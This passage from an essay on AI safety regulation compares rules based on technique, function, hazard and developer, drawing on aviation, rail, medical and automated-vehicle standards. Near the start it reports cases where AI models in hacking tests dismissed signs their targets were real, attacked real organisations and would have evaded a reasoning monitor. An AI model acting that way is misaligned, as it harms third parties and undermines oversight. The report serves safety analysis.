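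IMDA's framework focuses on agents built on generative AI, so its scope depends largely on technique. An ordinary script that moves trains falls outside that focus, however much access it has. The framework's advice gets stricter as the possible harm increases.

### A test that reached real systems

In real cases in 2026, one connection changed what an agent could do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four of them in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access while taking tests of their hacking ability. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

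In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' conduct also contributed. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm.

The incidents are good evidence that hazards arise from the whole system. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The same models might have produced much the same commands, but those commands would have reached only practice machines.

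However, the models behaved differently once they were connected, so the choice of model could affect whether the same faulty connection harmed anyone. One model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, although reruns suggested that this was partly luck. Another became much less likely to continue when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The model that worried Anthropic most kept going in reruns until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of that case, newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, but they still took some.

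This supports requiring evidence about the model more than it supports a rule triggered by the technique. All of these systems were language models, so a rule that named language models would have put the careful and the reckless ones in the same category. Technique matters more for telling them apart. Anthropic's researchers read the models' written reasoning, examined their internal activity, and reran them from chosen points with altered evidence. A hand-written attack script would need none of this, because a reviewer could see in the code that it attacks whatever address it receives.

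Evidence about a model also has limits. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't indicated a risk of misconduct this serious. The incidents happened in unusual conditions, with the normal safeguards off and an attack as the assigned task, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic later tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but it would have missed the worst case because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

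The depot can avoid needing some of this evidence. Suppose the assistant must never reassign a train that has already left. The depot could put that rule in the assistant's instructions, or it could set up the database account to block the change. IMDA prefers limits built into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its instructions. A reviewer can check a limit in the database like any other code, without knowing how the model behaves. If the rule is only in the instructions, the depot needs evidence that this particular model follows it, including when a report is misleading or there are signs that the model is working on a test copy.

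That evidence would be out of date as soon as the supplier replaced the model with a newer one. The assistant would still be a language model with the same tools, permissions and instructions, so a rule based only on the technique would not cover this change either.

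## What if AI writes the software but is not part of it?

The depot's maintenance assistant runs a language model every time it reads a report. An engineer can also have a language model write a program and then install the program without the model. The program may be a few hundred lines of ordinary code with no learned weights. A rule about products that contain machine learning wouldn't apply to it, even though a model wrote every line.

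The EU's AI Act is unclear on whether software written by AI counts as an AI system. Its preamble excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and someone who asks a model for a program hasn't defined its rules alone. Read literally, the exclusion would no longer cover much new software, even programs made of plain if-statements. The legislators probably didn't intend that, and a court could still decide that such a program doesn't "infer" anything and so isn't an AI system.

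### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. The new version contains no language model. Anthropic has shipped it inside its own coding tool since June, and Willison (2026) found the new version number in his copy of that tool.

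Claude also writes most of Anthropic's other code. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) reports that it wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from single digits in February 2025. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) describes a prospectus in which the share had passed 90% by September and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic doesn't explain what counts as a contribution, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. None of this is railway or aircraft software either, but a company that makes train brakes can buy the same tools.

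### How safety standards treat tools

Safety engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago with compilers, which translate the code people write into the instructions a processor runs. A faulty compiler can put a bug into a correct program.

In aviation, DO-330 covers such tools. RTCA published it alongside the main software standard, DO-178C. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, developers must qualify a tool if it automates, reduces or replaces part of the required process and nobody verifies its output. Tool qualification means showing that a development tool deserves that trust. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains the three criteria that determine how strict it is. Together with the software's level, they give one of five Tool Qualification Levels, from TQL-5 (the easiest) to TQL-1, which Rapita Systems, a testing company, also tabulates:

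| Criterion | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error | A code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and developers also use its results to cut other steps | A code analyser whose results let developers skip some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
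| 3. The tool could miss an error, but developers rely on it only for the item it checks | A program that checks code against a style standard | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The rail standard, EN 50716, sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that contributes to the finished code. A T2 tool, such as one that measures test coverage, can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one. The output of a T3 tool, such as a compiler, can end up in the finished code. CENELEC's "not recommended" grade for AI doesn't rule out using AI to write the software, because the grade concerns the product's architecture. The draft amendment prA1 would make this clearer.

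A language model can belong to any of these categories, depending on what an engineer uses it for. It is a T2 tool when it suggests tests and a T3 tool when it writes the braking code. It is harder to classify when it drafts requirements. CENELEC gives a requirements tool as an example of T1, but presumably meant one in which people write the requirements. If a model invents a requirement, the mistake could pass into the code.

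Both standards follow the principle that a tool needs to be trusted only to the extent that its output goes unchecked. In September 2026 EASA applied this principle to AI tools used by approved aviation organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA's statement doesn't mention code generators, but it fits them well.

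### One braking routine, with and without checks

Suppose a train's computer must apply the brakes in time to stop before a red signal. It should brake when the distance left is no more than *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes take hold, and *a* is the brakes' guaranteed deceleration. At 40 metres per second (144 km/h), with a two-second delay and a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, the train needs 80 + 1,000 = 1,080 metres to stop.

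If a language model writes the routine and leaves out the delay, the train would start braking 1,000 metres before the signal and stop 80 metres past it. The hazard analysis is the same whoever wrote the code, so we can assume that the routine has to meet SIL 4.

With independent verification, a reviewer traces each requirement to the code and finds that no line deals with the delay. A tester, working from the requirement rather than the code, calculates that the train must already be braking with 1,050 metres left, and the routine fails that test. CENELEC allows this approach when a tool replaces manual work, so developers can show that the tool's output is sound by the same steps they would use if a person had done the work. They must still justify choosing the tool, identify the failures it could introduce, and control which version they use, but they don't have to explain how the model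 works inside.

Now suppose the company has checked 500 of the model's routines, found no faults, and stops reviewing and testing routines individually. It is then relying on the model. For Level A aircraft software, that would call for TQL-1, and Pothon says the tool's developer then faces verification objectives much like those in DO-178C, including structural coverage. The camera network couldn't usefully meet those objectives, and a large language model is no easier to trace or cover. Even TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does, which is hard to imagine for a general-purpose model.

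The rail standard is more flexible. Evidence for a T3 tool can include a record of successful use, but a company that checks 500 routines and finds no faults can be 99% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 is faulty. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 is faulty, it would have to check about 46,000 routines and find no faults. CENELEC also requires a justification for each new version of the tool. The company can reuse evidence from an earlier version only if it shows, among other things, that the new one is unlikely to contain significant new faults. A compiler's supplier can list what changed between versions, but a model's supplier can't do this in any comparable way after retraining.

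In practice, then, the company has to keep checking the code. The tool rules lead to this result without mentioning AI, and they require less when the stakes are lower. For example, the rail standard doesn't require this evidence about a T3 tool's output for software at Basic Integrity.

### Proof in place of trust in the author

The company could also ask the model for a mathematical proof that the routine meets its specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming mechanically that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. A sound proof checker will reject a faulty proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

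Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues tried this arrangement in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* with Kind 2, a program that checks whether a design can ever violate a stated property. Kind 2 is complicated and would be laborious to qualify, so they had it produce a certificate for each result that a separate proof checker could verify. They found it feasible to qualify the checker under DO-330 instead of Kind 2. The same reasoning should apply to a language model, which is far harder to qualify than Kind 2.

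Models can already write many such proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) gave them formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automated proof, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Those results are more than a year old, and models have become much better at proofs since.

Translation validation is a related method for code converted from one form to another. Engineers prove that the output of each translation behaves like the input, rather than proving that the translator is always right. This is useful even after a proof about the source code because, as AdaCore points out, the compiler might not preserve what the proof established.

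Bun's translation from Zig to Rust introduced a bug in a line that both updated a list and checked the result. The Rust line looked almost identical to the Zig one, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version users receive, so the update disappeared there while the development version still worked. A validator that compared the released Zig and Rust versions should have found the difference, if it could handle a program of that size.

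It would not have found every bug. Claude also copied a mistake from the Zig code, in which the program could write one place past the end of a list, and a perfect translation would include that mistake.

As on the Paris Metro, a proof covers only what somebody specified. The braking formula assumes level track. On a downhill slope of 1 in 100, gravity reduces the deceleration from 0.8 to about 0.7 metres per second squared, and the train needs roughly 140 metres more to stop. A routine proved to follow the formula would still let the train pass the signal. If the model writes the specification too, it might prove something trivial, such as that the routine always returns either "brake" or "don't brake". So people still have to review the specification, although it is usually much shorter than the code.

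### When AI writes the tests as well

All of this depends on somebody doing the checking, and companies that use AI to write code will also want to use it for tests and reviews. If one model misreads the requirement and writes both the routine and its tests, it may leave the delay out of both. The test would then expect no braking at 1,050 metres, and the faulty routine would pass.

Sumner largely avoided this problem because Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig or Rust. A new braking system would have no earlier test suite to rely on. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but the translation still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. In one, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272,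 and real projects hit the limit.

Reviewers may also fall behind. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At 200 lines an hour, a reasonable speed for careful review, a person would need six and a half hours to read each minute's output. Bun's final change added just over a million lines, which would take one person about 5,000 hours to review, or nearly three working years. Sumner thinks writing the code by hand would have taken about as long, so full human review would have taken up most of the time saved.

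Sumner instead gave every piece of code to two other copies of Claude, which saw only the changes and were told to find faults. He read much of the code himself and checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies. This seems reasonable for Bun, and the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Under the tool rules, however, a company that reviewed brake software this way would be relying on the AI reviewers and would need evidence of how often they miss faults.

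The more serious objection is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI author. CENELEC separates the roles of programmer and verifier so that people in different roles are less likely to share a misconception. But it defines the holder of a role as a person, group or organisation, so two engineers who consult the same model would count as independent even if it gave them both the same wrong answer.

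Programmers working separately also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 separately written versions of one program and ran a million tests on them. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, far more than independent mistakes would explain. Language models may share mistakes even more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study didn't test code review, so the 60% figure may not apply to reviews of braking routines.

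Testing misses errors that the tester's model shares with the model that wrote the software. If the model writing the software gets 1 routine in 100 wrong and the tester's model shares half of those errors, at least 1 routine in 200 is faulty and still passes.

Review by a second copy is still useful. Sumner's reviewers caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. They seem better at catching slips like this than misunderstandings that every copy shares. The 19 regressions got past both the AI reviewers and the tests, and most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

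A different kind of checker would help more than another language model. CENELEC accepts tool diversity as evidence for a T3 tool, and one of its examples is a checker that works on different principles, such as one that applies fixed rules to the output. Pothon explains that in aviation, using dissimilar tools doesn't replace qualification, but it changes the development process and so affects whether and how strictly each tool must be qualified.

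Even if a developer checks everything, authorship therefore still matters in one respect. An assessor can't judge whether the checks were independent without knowing which model, if any, produced the code, the tests and the reviews. For the braking routine, the developer should record which model produced each, and have somebody work out the expected stopping distances from the requirement without using the model that wrote the code.

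## Can requirements attach to the function instead?

The train's braking routine had to meet SIL 4 whether an engineer or a language model wrote it, because a train that passes a red signal is equally dangerous either way. Supporters of function-based requirements would extend that reasoning to all software. A regulator would decide how strict its requirements should be based on what the system is for, and let the engineers choose the technique.

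The argument has three premises:

1. People come to harm through what a system does, not through how engineers built it.
2. Systems with the same function have the same stakes, because their failures could do the same harm.
3. Systems with the same stakes should face the same demands.

If requirements attach to the function, two systems with the same function should meet the same requirements, even if one is a neural network and the other is a set of if-statements. Regulators of medical devices and self-driving vehicles already work partly this way.

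### Medical software

In the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, as Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls each such use a "device software function". If a hospital app calculated drug doses and booked appointments, only the dose calculator would be a device function.

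In 2016 Congress removed some of these functions from the definition, including some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out one condition, that the software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes another, that health professionals must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

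These conditions don't name any technique. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the revised guidance doesn't mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. But some techniques make the review condition much harder to meet. Suppose two programs recommend doses of a blood thinner. One applies a published formula to the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and shows the calculation. The other is a neural network trained on 100,000 hospital records. A doctor can check the formula in a minute, but the network's developer would have to find some other way to let the doctor review the basis for a dose. The formula could therefore be exempt while the network counts as a device, even though both do the same job.

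That difference seems justified, because a doctor who can check a recommendation may catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. But it also means that two systems with the same function face different demands, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

For software that remains a device, the FDA names the technique. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the agency's January 2025 draft guidance covers devices with at least one AI-enabled software function and recommends what their makers should submit before sale. The guidance emphasises transparency, bias, data quality and the management of later changes, among other things, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025). Intended medical use therefore determines which products the FDA regulates, while the technique affects what evidence it wants to see.

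### Self-driving vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to a purely function-based rule. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The test is the same whether the vehicle steers using a neural network or hand-written code. The government must write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

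The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) sets out ten draft principles that describe good driving, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to the emergency services. The Department considers this standard higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The Department left out explainability because it thinks other parts of the regulatory system can deal with it better.

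The Department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met it. Suppose careful and competent drivers cause one death every 200 million miles. By the formula used earlier for crossing detectors, a company would need about 920 million miles without causing a death to show with 99% confidence that its vehicles do better. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take over 18 years to cover that distance.

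Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. The Department cites Waymo's finding that its driverless cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. But Waymo had to put cars on the road to collect that evidence, and the government has to authorise a vehicle before the vehicle has a similar record in Britain.

The United Nations has adopted a similar approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that its vehicle standards forum approved global rules in June that require automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human's. The rules come in two versions because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, such as the US, let manufacturers certify their own. Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. According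 to a United Nations notice (2026), it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft version of the global rules for automated vehicles that would apply to the US and some other countries. The draft says that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must detect and respond to relevant objects, but it sets no numerical thresholds and requires no particular technology. Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral and use-case agnostic".

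The UN rules rely on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road, rather than mainly on pass-or-fail tests, as a Japanese official explained in a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. At an earlier meeting, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, Russia's expert argued that AI is only a design feature of a vehicle and should have no design requirements of its own. He also thought an AI system's performance was impossible to verify, which would be a problem for a rule based only on performance.

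Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, thinks that comparing a vehicle with a hypothetical good driver is not enough without objective criteria and independent assessment. It warns that the manufacturer alone would otherwise decide whether its vehicle is safe enough. In the group's survey, 79% of US adults at least somewhat supported a "vision test", in which a vehicle must detect people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would still be function-based, but an outsider could check the result.

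The UK has proposed guidance on this point for the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they determine the careful driver's level of safety, and would let them use different methods. One company might compare its cars with a mathematical model of an alert driver, while another might have examiners judge how well its cars drive. Both would formally meet the same requirement, though one method could easily be more lenient.

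### Do equal stakes justify equal demands?

The premise that people come to harm through what a system does is hard to dispute, but "what a system does" can mean either its purpose, such as driving a car, or its actual behaviour, including mistakes nobody intended. A function-based rule attaches to the purpose, but the behaviour causes the harm. Two systems built to drive cars could behave quite differently in fog. An assessor has to predict that behaviour before the vehicle goes on sale, and the technique used to build the system affects which prediction methods work.

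Function is only a rough guide to a system's stakes. A shuttle that circles a campus at 10 miles an hour and a lorry on a motorway both drive themselves, but the lorry can kill far more people. The UN rules allow for this by making manufacturers describe the roads, speeds and weather their system is designed for. A rule-maker could likewise divide "driving" into narrower functions, but the more conditions it adds, the closer it comes to analysing each system separately.

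The premise about equal demands matters most for AI. Suppose a regulator decides that neither blood-thinner program may recommend a dangerous dose more than once in 10,000 patients. A reviewer could assess the formula by checking the medical research behind it, reading the code and testing the extreme values. Testers of the network would need about 46,000 cases with no dangerous dose, by the earlier calculation, and would have to show that those cases resemble the hospital's own patients. If the regulator insisted on identical evidence, it would have to ask the formula's developer for training records that don't exist, or accept a code review of the network that couldn't find a dangerous dose.

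A defender of function-based rules could reply that "the same demands" means the same degree of confidence, not the same documents. On that reading the argument is strong, and it is a good reason not to set a stricter target for a system just because it uses machine learning. But someone still has to work out what evidence gives that confidence for each technique, so the assessment has to consider the technique too.

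The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) finds that simple comparisons between automated and human-driven vehicles are difficult to use in certification. It recommends that developers be able to explain how their systems reach decisions, and that authorities or trusted third parties be able to check the training data. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that overall comparisons can hide important differences. For example, a fleet could cause fewer deaths in total but more deaths among cyclists. If the training images contained few cyclists, that might explain the difference.

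### Who decides what the function is?

Function-based rules usually start from what the developer says the product is for, which gives developers an incentive to claim less. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises makers of wearables to check that their claims and marketing focus on general wellness and avoid specific diseases. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows how much a product's classification depends on wording. A company could sell the same wristband, with the same sensor and program, as one that "helps you understand your sleep" or one that "detects sleep apnoea". Someone with apnoea who gets a reassuring score from the wellness version may still put off seeing a doctor.

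A regulator can consider how people use a product, not just how its developer describes it, as the European Commission proposes to do with general-purpose agents. Developers then gain less from describing their products narrowly, but this approach also removes some of the certainty that a fixed list of functions was meant to provide.

Lists of uses also go out of date, though probably more slowly than lists of techniques. The AI Act's original list of prohibitions, for example, didn't mention "nudification" software. A broad function such as driving lasts longer, but regulators still have to define its boundaries. In May 2026, the UN's vehicle experts discussed a proposal to count animals as road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some questioned whether a car should then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a later meeting.

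### Models with no single function

A general-purpose AI model can write a wedding speech and also find security flaws in a bank's software. Its developer can't list everything people will use it for, and someone planning an attack won't declare that purpose to a regulator. Rule-makers have therefore looked for other triggers to identify "frontier" models, the small group that might cause exceptional harm:

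| Trigger | What it measures | When a regulator could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations used to build the model | Before training, as an estimate |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Once there is a model to test |
| Size of developer | Yearly spending or revenue | Before training |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Training this model on two trillion more tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

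California, New York and Illinois all use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* says such rules are attractive because compute is fairly easy to measure, correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and costs so much at this scale that small developers are automatically exempt.

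A compute threshold is a technique-based trigger because compute is a fact about how the developer built the model. It is unusual in depending on the amount of training rather than the kind. Legislators chose it as a proxy for capability, and the EU is fairly open about this, since it lets a developer rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

Training compute has become a worse proxy for capability as training methods have changed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also do better when given longer to work on a question, which does not add to their training compute. Maldonado points to distillation,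 in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one and get much of its ability at a fraction of the cost.

More models also pass the threshold every year. The first known to pass 10²⁶ operations was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites a forecast that about 30 notable models will have passed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Which operations count is also disputable, and a company close to the threshold would have a strong interest in the answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed training runs, or the compute it used to generate artificial training data.

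### Is a capability a function?

Testing what a model can do avoids these problems. Suppose a government laboratory gives a model a simulated company network and asks it to break in. If the model takes over the network without human help, the laboratory knows that the model could be dangerous if misused, however little compute went into training it.

Some developers already grade their own models by capability. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework called for safeguards on models rated "Critical", its highest rating, during development as well as at release.

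A function is what somebody intends a system to do, while a capability is anything it can do, intended or not. Developers don't sell general-purpose models for breaking into companies, so a rule based on intended purpose could miss a model that can do it. A rule based on capability keeps the main advantage of one based on function, which is that it applies whatever the technique. A hand-written program that took over a company's network would be just as worrying as a model that did. Capability can also be tested, so a developer can't avoid the rule by rewording its marketing.

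But measured capability depends heavily on the conditions of the test. If the testers turn off a model's safeguards and leave the network undefended, the model may do more than an ordinary customer could get it to do. A test can also understate what a model can do if the testers give it poor tools or too little time.

Tests also become outdated quickly, because a network that no model can beat one year may be easy for the next year's models. A law that named a particular test would soon need a different test. Nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then a careless developer may already have let it be stolen. Compute is therefore useful as an early, rough way to decide which developers should test their models, though it is a poor measure of how dangerous those models are.

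### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating frontier AI at the level of the company. The law would cover developers whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed some threshold. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. They don't apply the proposal to narrow systems, such as face recognition, and they accept that rules on models and uses would still have a smaller role.

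Their main reason is that much of the danger doesn't come from any one model. Developers combine several models with tools and other software, and the combination can do things no part could do alone. An employee might also sabotage an internal safety system, or leak a discovery that makes powerful models cheaper to build. A regulator that supervised the whole company could examine these risks without first assigning each one to a model, much as financial regulators supervise banks whose products change constantly.

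Some rules already attach requirements to the company. California applies its strictest frontier AI requirements only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and the UN driving rules require an audited safety management system from every manufacturer they cover.

Spending is still a proxy, however, and distillation weakens it as much as it weakens compute, because a small firm could copy much of a frontier model's ability without coming near the threshold. A large developer might also divide its work among subsidiaries and partners, so the law would need rules for adding up their spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to proxies as such, and they are probably right that hiding a billion dollars of spending is harder for a company than arguing about how to count operations.

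Because so few companies are covered, they may also have too much influence over their regulator. An article in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. The article argues that careful governance design could limit both dangers, but most people with the necessary expertise would presumably have worked for one of the companies.

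Applying requirements to the company also doesn't settle what it must prove about a particular product. Suppose a hospital buys a dose calculator built on a frontier model. An audit might show that the model's developer protects its secrets and tests for dangerous capabilities, but the hospital would still need evidence that the calculator works out the right dose for its patients.

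## Can requirements attach to the hazard instead?

The hospital needs evidence about one calculator and its own patients. To meet a hazard-based requirement, the developer has to provide that kind of evidence. It works out how the system could hurt somebody in the setting where it will be used, then shows that it has dealt with each possibility. Developers usually present the result as an assurance case, also called a safety case.

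### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. A radar detects an object ahead and calculates how soon the car would hit it. If that time is less than four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a person.

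The team first specified that SMIRK would operate on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They kept the setting simple so they could finish the case.

They then held a workshop to identify hazards and found two. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake hard for something that isn't a person, which they called ghost braking. They rated ghost braking as slightly less severe but much harder to control, because the driver can't counteract it. Someone who thought only about the function, detecting pedestrians, could easily overlook the second hazard.

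Next came the safety requirements. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. For the learned part, this means recognising pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds' warning, and rejecting images unlike those it trained on. The team then set numerical targets, including these:

| What the team measured | Target |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians within 80 m | 93% |
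| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 1 per 1,000 images |
| Runs of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% |
| Error in a pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm |

The 80-metre figure fits the speed limit, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The 93% figure has a weaker basis, because Borg and colleagues took it from a worked example in published guidance and then checked in tests that it was good enough for SMIRK. The fourth target is probably the hardest to meet. If the network missed 7% of images independently, about 4% of five-image runs would contain more than one miss.

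For evidence, the team generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with objects such as cones. They trained the network on three adult figures. Engineers who had no part in developing the network ran the final test, which used a businesswoman, a child and a road worker that were not in the training data. The team also planned to test the whole system in 38 scenarios, chosen from 2,754 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, appeared in at least one scenario.

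The last step was to argue that all this is enough. Borg and colleagues used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York with six stages covering scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the developer writes part of the argument and attaches documents to support it, 34 in all. AMLAS applies only to machine learning, so even here much of the evidence depends on the technique, although the hazards determine what the developer has to show with it.

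A reader of the case can find its weak points. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so SMIRK may miss someone lying in the road. To prevent ghost braking, a second network rejects unfamiliar images, and SMIRK then ignores a rejected object for the rest of the encounter. If the network wrongly rejected a child in one image, SMIRK would not brake for that child later. An assessor could ask how often that happens, but a general checklist probably would not include the question.

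### When nothing has broken

SMIRK could miss a pedestrian while every part worked as designed. The main car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm from a system that has no fault but can't perceive its surroundings well enough, or that drivers misuse in foreseeable ways. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. If the risk is too high, they change the function, perhaps by limiting it to lower speeds, and repeat the analysis. They test known dangerous scenarios and search for new ones, adding any they find to the list. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a dangerous scenario that nobody has found. That estimate is the hardest part, for the same reason that testing can't demonstrate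 very low failure rates.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and measurements that continue after the product is in use. Adler and Klaes describe these measurements, called safety performance indicators, as a way to check whether the claims and assumptions in a safety case are true in practice. Suppose the safety case for a warehouse robot assumes people step in front of it once a day. If the robot records this happening five times a day, its maker has to revise the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

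### From a flight to a single picture

SMIRK's 93% came from an example, but a developer can derive such a number from the hazard. Pai does this for the system that warns taxiing pilots about "No Entry" signs, in these steps:

1. Pilots are already looking out for the signs, so a failure of the alert counts as minor. Aviation guidance allows one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into the hazard, divides that allowance among the parts of the system. Missed signs get 4 in 10,000 flights.
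3. An average flight passes two signs, which leaves 2 misses in 10,000 signs.
4. The system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more of its twelve pictures. If the network misses each picture independently with probability *p*, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*) for *i* from 7 to 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4%.
5. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. The system would then miss about 1 sign in 20,000.

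An assessor can question any of these steps. For instance, if pilots came to rely on the alert and stopped looking for signs, a failure would no longer be minor, and every later number would change.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the target were a hundred times stricter, the permitted miss rate would fall only from about 12% to about 6%, because seven independent misses in twelve pictures are so unlikely. Pai uses the assumption only to set the requirement and says developers must verify the system on realistic sequences. By the earlier testing formula, they would need about 23,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss to show with 99% confidence that the system meets its target. He also leaves out false alarms, which makes the requirements too lenient.

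Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for a component can create false confidence, because their effect on the whole system may be unclear. SMIRK's testers, for example, counted a detection as false if the network's box around a pedestrian overlapped the correct box too little, even when braking would have been right. Schnitzer and colleagues want safety, AI and domain experts to judge such results together and record their reasons.

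### Why ExamAI rejected new tables

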